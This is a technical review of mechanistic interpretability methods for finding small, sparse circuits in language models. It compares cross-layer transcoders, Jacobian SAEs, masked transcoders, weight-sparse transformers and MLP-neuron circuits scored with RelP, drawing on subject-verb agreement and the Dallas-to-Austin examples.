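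Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. They hadn't tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported in a comment that it made little difference to how the active features were distributed across layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from more than 3,000 to about 400. But when Lindsey and colleagues restricted crosscoders similarly, performance changed steadily with the size of the window, and no size was obviously best.

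The evidence from language models is less clear. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders with a matched training setup had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. The two types of transcoder for Gemma came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of this result.

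Features are less concentrated in the first layer in Qwen3-8B. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers received the most features, with a peak of 14.4 per token in layer 16, and the last layer received only 0.9. The early layers still received more than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, which fits the argument that features there are useful because they can write to every later layer.

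Lange and colleagues also compared explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase in the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The separate transcoders had features that responded to lists of present-tense verbs and helped to promote "sell". These features were active in 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and in none of 20 control texts. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers could not find an equivalent in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the phrase. They acknowledge that this could be correct and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the separate transcoders.

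### How much the objection matters

One reply is that a mismatch with the model's internal steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. A commenter on the work of Lange and colleagues suggested giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1, to see whether the transcoder's shortcut would then produce different answers. Lange and colleagues answered that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still be different, as two methods of multiplying numbers are. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model does if its second layer is damaged, even when the ordinary outputs agree.

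Ameisen and colleagues accept that a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model, and they test their graphs with interventions. Because attention is frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost guaranteed to have the predicted effect on the features directly linked to it, so only the effects further along the path are a real test of the graph.

Merged features are also harder to intervene on. If a merged feature writes to layers 2 and 3, part of the original signal in layer 3 may have been caused by the signal in layer 2. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs would then count that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, but this also blocks any indirect effects within the range.

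Separate transcoders are not necessarily more faithful. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature and compared the effects in the original and local replacement models, both designs predicted the direction of the changes about equally well. One layer after the perturbation, the separate transcoders had smaller errors overall, but with the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. A long chain of features also has more places where a missing feature can interrupt the explanation.

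One merged feature is a reasonable summary of the plural-noun features only if the later layers just strengthen the same signal. Lange and colleagues suggest checking this by blocking the earlier layer's result from reaching the later layer. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably working in parallel. If it fails, the later layer depends on the earlier one, but it could still be amplifying the signal instead of computing something new. A change in the signal's direction would suggest a new computation but not prove it, because directions can drift even when a feature still responds to the same text.

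## Training for few connections

Sharing features across layers can remove duplicate connections, but training these designs doesn't directly reward having few connections. Other methods explicitly train for sparse connections. Each changes the features used to describe a model, the replacement for part of the model, or the model itself.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, made an early attempt without SAEs. They looked for new axes for each layer's activations so that each axis would affect few axes in the next layer. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that rotating and rescaling the existing axes would be enough to find the features.

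The method works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it drops directions in which the activations hardly vary and rescales the rest so that they all vary equally. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the features already chosen for the next one, over many inputs. It rotates the axes to match the Jacobian's singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches without mixing. Finally, it drops directions that barely affect the next layer.

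For example, suppose a layer has two axes, *a* and *b*, that vary equally and independently, and the next layer's features are 2*a* + 2*b* and *a* − *b*. Each axis affects both features, so there are four edges. Rotating the axes to *p* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *q* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 turns the features into 2.83*p* and 1.41*q*, which leaves two edges. The rotation works perfectly because the layer is linear. In a real model the slopes differ from one input to the next, so a single rotation has to be a compromise, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not prove that their rotation gives the fewest edges.

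They tested the result by removing the smallest edges first, much as SCALAR later did, and compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the axes along which activations vary most. In all five small image classifiers, the method needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer, and in one of them 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. That network also had an axis that separated animals from vehicles. Setting this axis to its average value for the correct category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. In five transformers trained on modular addition, the method always needed fewer edges than PCA across attention, but across the MLP it did so in only three.

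The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the prediction loss rose by 0.1 with either set of axes, and the new axes had only a slight and inconsistent advantage. If there are 768 axes on each side, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, even a 95% cut leaves about 29,000 edges. The four most important axes tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. They suspect that their starting assumption was wrong for language models. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

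### Jacobian SAEs

SAEs allow for more features than dimensions, but their usual training loss ignores connections. Farnik and colleagues added the missing incentive. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sum of the absolute slopes between upstream and downstream features, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the result is a pair of ordinary TopK SAEs.

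This penalty favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Suppose a downstream feature responds to one direction in the MLP's input, with a slope of 1 along it. If four perpendicular upstream features share that direction equally, each has a slope of 0.5, and together they add 2.0 to the sum. A single feature that points along the direction adds only 1.0. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the upstream features until one points along that direction.

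The main obstacle was the size of the Jacobian, which has about a trillion entries with 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch. TopK keeps only *k* features active on each side, but this alone doesn't make the other entries zero. Raising an inactive upstream feature slightly above zero would still change the MLP's input, and so the downstream features, even though the SAE can never output more than *k* active features. Farnik and colleagues therefore apply TopK again at the start of the function they differentiate. A slightly raised feature still misses the top *k*, so its Jacobian entries are zero. With *k* = 32, only about a million entries remain to be computed.

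They also worked out a formula for the remaining entries, which follows from the chain rule:

$$J = E\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W_1\,D.$$

Here $D$ contains the directions of the *k* active upstream features, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two weight matrices, $\phi'$ contains the slope of each neuron's activation function on the current token, and $E$ contains the encoder directions of the *k* active downstream features. Training a pair this way on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

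The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, matters more. When $\lambda$ is small, reconstruction is close to that of ordinary SAEs. As $\lambda$ grows, reconstruction gets worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. For Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.5$, which made the Jacobian much sparser while damaging the model's predictions only slightly more than ordinary SAEs do. In an automated test, the features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. The most strongly connected pairs of features generally made sense too, but the researchers consider interpreting such pairs a subtle problem and left it for later work.

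A penalty like this might produce sparse connections even in a network that has learned nothing. To check, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer with random weights. The trained model had a sparser Jacobian even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased its sparsity by a larger proportion than the random model's. The comparison is better evidence than interpretability scores, since earlier work had found that SAE features get similar scores on random and trained transformers. It shows that training creates some structure the penalty can use, but it doesn't test whether any particular connection is right.

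A later test was less favourable. Fillingham and colleagues compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs on their toy transformer, using SCALAR:

| MLP layer | SCALAR score with Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 9.55% better |
| 3 | 14.1% worse |
| Sum of all four | 8.54% better |

The result for layer 0 barely affects the total, because scores there are tiny for both kinds of SAE. It is also very uncertain, with a margin of 336 percentage points. Fillingham and colleagues blame the result on a badly chosen penalty strength, which may also explain part of the loss in layer 3. A penalty of zero gives an ordinary pair of SAEs, so a well-tuned penalty should never do much worse than that pair. But the researchers tuned the penalty for SCALAR itself, and the overall gain was still small. SCALAR also counts reconstruction errors, unlike the share of large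 Jacobian entries.

Jacobian SAEs work only across MLPs. Fillingham and colleagues couldn't train them effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention. Even across an MLP, they first had to replace the toy model's normalisation with a simpler operation to keep the Jacobian manageable. The original formula also assumes GPT-2's MLP design. Most recent models use gated MLPs, but Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be easy to extend to them.

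In the agreement circuits, many edges between number detectors only measure the overlap of feature directions in the residual stream. A penalty on the MLP's slopes doesn't cover those edges, which limits what the method could do for these circuits.

### Sparsely connected transcoders

A Jacobian penalty makes connections weaker without removing them, so anyone drawing a circuit still has to choose a threshold. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders remove most connections entirely. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes masking the virtual weights during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. A researcher tried this on Pythia-70M in 2025 in an early-stage project.

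The replacement model consists of cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. Let $V_{ud}$ be the matrix of virtual weights from an upstream dictionary $u$ to a downstream dictionary $d$, and let $M_{ud}$ be a mask of the same shape that contains only zeros and ones. Leaving out constant offsets, the downstream feature values are

$$\tilde{f}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\,\tilde{f}_u\Big),$$

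where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Suppose three upstream features have values of 2, 1 and 4 and virtual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02 to a downstream feature. Its input is then 1.38. If the mask removes the third connection, the input is 1.3. An attribution graph could also hide the weak edge, but the 0.08 would still be part of the calculation. Here the replacement model runs without it.

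A mask of zeros and ones provides no gradient for training, so training instead adjusts a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. The model uses a one if the number is above 0.5 and a zero otherwise, but calculates gradients as if it had used the number itself. A penalty pushes the numbers down, so a connection remains only if removing it would worsen the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The same mask, and therefore the same set of connections, applies to every input.

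Once the calculation has started, each layer's features are computed from earlier features and not from the original model's activations. The replacement still uses the original's attention patterns and normalisation, and every feature has direct, unmasked access to the token embeddings. Training also runs the dictionaries on the original activations and rewards accurate reconstruction in both modes. Without the runs on original activations, errors in the early layers would give later layers bad training inputs, and the replacement might learn to compute the activations differently from the original model.

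Reconstruction improved with more connections, but even with none masked it was worse than that of standard dictionaries, because errors build up from layer to layer. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, the researcher examined the first three working features in each of four dictionaries. Most had a recognisable meaning, such as capitalised words after "of" or function definitions, though one had no discernible pattern. The feature for capitalised words had 169 incoming connections, far too many to read one by one. The researcher doubted that these graphs gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, and expected obvious benefits only below about 20 connections.

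Many features also died during training, meaning they never activated on about a million test tokens. The standard dictionaries had a similar problem, so the masks were probably not the main cause, but even more features were dead when the masks were in use. This makes the results hard to judge, because a dictionary with few working features reconstructs badly however it is connected.

Feature splitting creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose a later feature responds to any animal, but the earlier dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals. The later feature then needs hundreds of connections, whereas it would need only one if the earlier dictionary had a single "animal" feature. With a limit of 20 connections, the later feature would miss most animals.

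The dictionary could include both "animal" and "elephant", since some later computations need the general concept and others the specific one. But if the elephant direction already contains what all animals have in common, activating both features would count that part twice. The SAE can avoid this by switching off "animal" whenever "elephant" is active, which is the same absorption that affected "starts with S" and "short". Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes, may reduce the problem. Researchers can still group the animal features into a supernode by hand.

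*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that nearly half of the sampled virtual weights helped the model's predictions, which suggests that masking would not be enough if the features stayed fixed. Sparsely connected transcoders learn the features and the mask together, so in principle they could find features that need fewer connections. The Pythia-70M results are too rough to show whether they do.

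### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train the language model itself to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models that read and write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights they keep falls gradually, typically over the first half of training.

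With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels leaves fewer weights for other uses, so training favors keeping each concept in one place. Researchers can then use the neurons and channels themselves as nodes, without a dictionary.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

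A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over 20 tasks, than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without them.

The circuit that closes quoted text shows how readable the result can be. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

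The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and comparing the average to a threshold. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it close too many. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the full model, and the first also did so in dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence for the account than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

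But that circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

### The cost of sparse weights

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

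Better software could reduce this inefficiency, but much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These fast units are inefficient when a matrix's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect weight-sparse models to match the abilities of the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026.

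### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some did. But several checks suggested that the circuits did not show how the full models worked.

In one check, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. If a search can find a small circuit for a task the model never learned, finding one for a real task is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

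Another check used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In every sentence used to find circuits, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those cases right. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that met the target loss, but many of these circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

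Individual nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but had a negative value on female names in the circuit. An attention head that focused on the person's name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the circuit, which worked only because the remaining nodes ignored every other word.

Drori points out that these results are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training. They may also overstate the problem for the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Normalisation can also make a weak signal look sufficient, because the final rescaling step amplifies whatever is left when most nodes are gone. Fixing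 the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger, but it didn't reliably solve the problem with same-gender sentences.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight in an MLP to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. A rule was considered good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of all tokens.

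On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model reliably passed the test, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained by Drori. The rate was 1.5% in a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Most weights in the sparse models also failed, but sparse training still seems to make the weights themselves easier to understand, even if some published circuits are wrong. Part of the gap may arise because removing a single weight from a dense model usually has too little effect to describe.

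### Applying sparse weights to existing models

A circuit found in a weight-sparse model explains that model's behaviour, but most researchers want to understand models that already exist. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with *bridges*, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP sublayer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model, finish in the other, and still give predictions close to the dense model's.

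In one test, researchers gave a four-layer dense model a text that opened with a double quotation mark. They moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change to the information about whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two cases suggest that the models represent some of the same information in corresponding places, but not that they process it in the same way.

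*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the existing model's weights instead. The method approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. For example, 16 equal weights that connect four inputs to four outputs can become one unit with four incoming and four outgoing edges. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of real activations, so the approximation is most accurate for the kinds of activations the matrix receives in practice.

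Yan and colleagues compared this method with transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well. Its circuits typically needed fewer edges to reach the same performance, and building its units took less than 1% as much data. The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, is far bigger than any weight-sparse transformer, but they replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, after training the nonzero values further to stop errors from building up. The edges still connect to individual neurons and residual stream channels, which may have several meanings, so having fewer edges doesn't by itself make a circuit readable.

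Other researchers reported in 2026 that further training can make an existing model's attention sparse while preserving its performance. This reduces the connections between tokens, which most of the other methods do not change.

### Changing the description, a replacement or the model

These methods differ in what their edges describe and in how an explanation based on them can fail:

| Method | What it changes | What an edge is | Main risk |
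|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | The axes used to describe activations | An estimated contribution | The model's features may not fit any set of axes |
| Jacobian SAEs | The features used to describe activations | A slope through the original MLP | Sparser slopes at the cost of worse reconstruction |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | A replacement for most of the model | A virtual weight that the mask keeps | The replacement may work differently from the model |
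| Sparse Weight Decomposition | A replacement for weight matrices | A nonzero entry in a factor | Approximation errors, and nodes with mixed meanings |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The model | A nonzero weight | The findings may not apply to dense models |

In the earlier example, where two layers each have three overlapping plural features, a penalty on connections would favour dictionaries with one plural feature per layer. A mask could instead delete six of the nine links and adjust the other three to compensate. The graph would be equally sparse whether the deleted links were redundant or had carried distinct information about the noun. A weight-sparse model might learn a single channel for plurals, but Pythia-70M could still use several.

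None of these studies tested subject-verb agreement. The most direct comparison would apply the first four methods to the same model, find a circuit with each for the same agreement sentences, and count the edges each circuit needs to reach the same faithfulness. Testing the circuits on sentences with a different structure from those used to find them would help catch the kind of shortcut that Drori found.

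## Circuits built from neurons

Every method so far trains a dictionary, a replacement for part of the model, or the model itself. Arora and colleagues argue that small circuits don't require this, because a model's own MLP neurons work about as well as SAE features. They tested this on the agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs for that model.

### Which numbers count as neurons

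Marks and colleagues treated the entries of the sublayer outputs and the residual stream as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B.

They think the reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, to 1 and 3, ReLU changes neither, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The rotation has changed the result, so the computation depends on the neurons' axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

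The entries of the MLP's output don't have this status. The residual stream adds them to its running total, and later matrices can read any direction equally easily. Someone could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same predictions. Training therefore puts little pressure on any single entry to have its own meaning.

Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and its vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it adds (2, −2, 2, 2). A circuit needs one node to preserve this effect if its nodes are neurons, but four if its nodes are output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries.

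Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 "neurons" in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half of the models' performance. Those figures are still valid for output and residual stream entries, but they are poor evidence about the neurons inside MLPs. Dividing 50,000 by 100 gives 500, about the number of features and SAE errors in the Gemma circuits, but this is a rough guide because the 50,000 also includes entries from outside the MLPs. There is no similar estimate for Pythia-70M because Arora and colleagues did not test it.

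### Scoring neurons with one backward pass

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP (relevance patching), a scoring method that another group developed at the same time. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's value by a slope. But it calculates the slope in a simplified version of the model, with these parts frozen at their values for the current input:

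- the attention weights;
- the divisor used in normalisation;
- the factor σ(*z*) in the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input *z* by σ(*z*), a number between 0 and 1.

Freezing σ(*z*) makes the slope equal to SiLU's average slope between zero and *z*. At *z* = −2, the average slope is 0.12 but the ordinary slope is −0.09, so attribution patching, which uses the ordinary slope, would give this step the wrong sign. Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but Arora and colleagues ran it with ten backward passes, whereas RelP needs only one.

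The method needs one more correction because Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's value is a product of two quantities computed from the same input:

$$h = \sigma(g)\, g\, u.$$

Suppose $g = 2x$ and $u = 5x$, and the input is $x = 1$. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the neuron's value $h$ is 0.88 × 2 × 5 = 8.8. With σ frozen, $h = 8.8x^2$, which has a slope of 17.6 at $x = 1$. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 17.6, twice the neuron's actual value. The *half rule* divides the gradient through the product by two, restoring the correct total. Without it, a path's score would double at every gated MLP.

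Averaged over the four agreement templates, RelP reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The final test uses the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect only the choice of neurons. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues found the circuits without paired sentences and used zero as the patch value.

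The neurons did as well as the SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits had the advantage of being able to include a whole SAE error as a single node. But the test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves attention intact. The result therefore shows only that 200 neurons are enough when every attention head is available, not that 200 neurons perform the task by themselves.

RelP is also not always the best method. Arora and colleagues tested it on a separate benchmark, where the components are attention heads and whole MLPs, and found an average error of 0.08, the same as for a version of attribution patching.

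### Few neurons, many edges

To score the edges, Arora and colleagues calculate what share of a downstream neuron's value comes from an upstream neuron, then multiply that share by the downstream neuron's score. If the downstream neuron has a value of 5 and a score of 0.4, and the upstream neuron contributes 2 of the 5, the edge gets a weight of 2/5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Of the three ways tested to calculate the contribution, the best was RelP with the MLPs between the two neurons held constant, which leaves only the direct effect. RelP without this restriction and integrated gradients both needed more edges to reach the same faithfulness.

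Even the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. With 1,000 candidate neurons, each would have about 100 incoming edges on average, far too many for a person to read. Arora and colleagues call this 10% of the candidate edges, but 1,000 neurons form only about 500,000 pairs, so 20% seems closer. The test also left the dropped edges between the remaining neurons intact, so the number needed could be higher.

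### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study, had used a cross-layer transcoder to trace these steps in another model.

For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Anthropic study. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any other group except "state" also changed the top answer in the expected way.

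One neuron in layer 23, automatically described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had an especially clear role. Changing its strength alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

These interventions are good evidence that individual neurons can represent steps in the model's reasoning. The match with the Anthropic groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons and knew which groups to expect. The diagram also doesn't show what the other 234 neurons do.

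### The case that neurons were readable all along

A small neuron circuit is useful only if people can tell what its neurons do. Several publications in late 2026 argued that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts.

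According to the essay, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts expanded from a single concept during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final form might think the combination was arbitrary.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay containing the estimate little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

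A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only some of its MLP units. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those units raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Some neurons were still "genuinely polysemantic".

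*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

This is consistent with the 200-neuron result, because an agreement circuit only has to reproduce the difference between a singular and a plural subject, while inneratom-ai's neurons have to preserve the whole prediction on ordinary text. Small circuits for particular behaviours therefore won't necessarily add up to a small explanation of the model.

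In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. They read these outputs with the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. In both contexts, it promotes "John". The neuron's automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

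In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that the directions of crosscoder features drifted substantially across layers. Both results could be right if a direction can change somewhat and still promote the same words.

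### What learned features still offer

The existing labels for neurons are often poor, though the neurons may be readable in principle. In Arora and colleagues' circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, a neuron in layer 17 responds positively to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic label for positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories". (The label for negative activations does mention a plural suffix.) Another neuron, in layer 19, responds negatively to plural subjects in English, but its label for negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers identified both roles by reading examples.

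*NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague labels partly to writing a single description for a neuron that responds to several distinct patterns. To understand a circuit, a reader needs to know which of those patterns matters on the current input. This is easier with an SAE feature that fires on only one pattern.

In the earlier comparisons, which found features easier to interpret than neurons, Marks and colleagues also appear to have used output and residual stream entries as the neurons. A fair comparison would instead ask people to label features and MLP neurons taken from circuits for the same sentences.

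Learned features have a clearer advantage outside the MLPs. An attention head applies its nonlinear function to its attention weights, not to the individual entries of the information it copies, so those entries aren't a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't have one either. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention has to bring the subject's number to "cars" before the model can predict "have". The highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, while those at "cars" are mostly in the late layers. A graph of MLP neurons can connect the two groups, but it represents the attention heads that carry the signal only as part of its edges. An SAE on the attention output can make the signal a node. The graph can also include the heads, as Yao and colleagues did in their agreement circuit for Pythia-1B.

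Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the model to compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If so, two neurons with unrelated roles would often have a small virtual weight between them, even if neither neuron mixes features, because they are connected through the residual stream. These small weights may account for some of the 100,000 edges.

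Concepts can also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these generally represented concepts related to the fact. A single learned feature could summarise such a group, but researchers working with neurons have to form the group themselves. Arora and colleagues did this for Texas, and they name better methods for clustering and describing neurons as a priority. Grouping neurons raises the same problems as grouping SAE features into supernodes.

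This extra work may not matter for some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Duplicated concepts in the neuron basis

Using neurons avoids some causes of duplication. The model has a fixed set of neurons, so an explanation doesn't depend on an SAE's dictionary size or random seed. Neurons also aren't trained with an SAE's sparsity penalty, which can fold a general feature into a more specific one.

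Using a neuron graph also eliminates pass-through chains. If a neuron in layer 17 adds a plural signal to the residual stream, the signal can reach layer 30 without any neuron in between copying it. The graph represents this path as a single edge from layer 17 to layer 30.

But the neuron basis can't merge signals that the model produces more than once. The plural neurons in layers 17 and 19 are each active at the subject and the preposition, and the one in layer 19 also matters at the last word before the verb. Because the circuit treats each position separately, these two neurons account for at least five nodes. Yao and colleagues found ten plural detectors spread over seven layers of Pythia-1B. These have 42 possible edges from an earlier layer to a later one. If five later neurons promote verb forms, there are up to 50 more edges.

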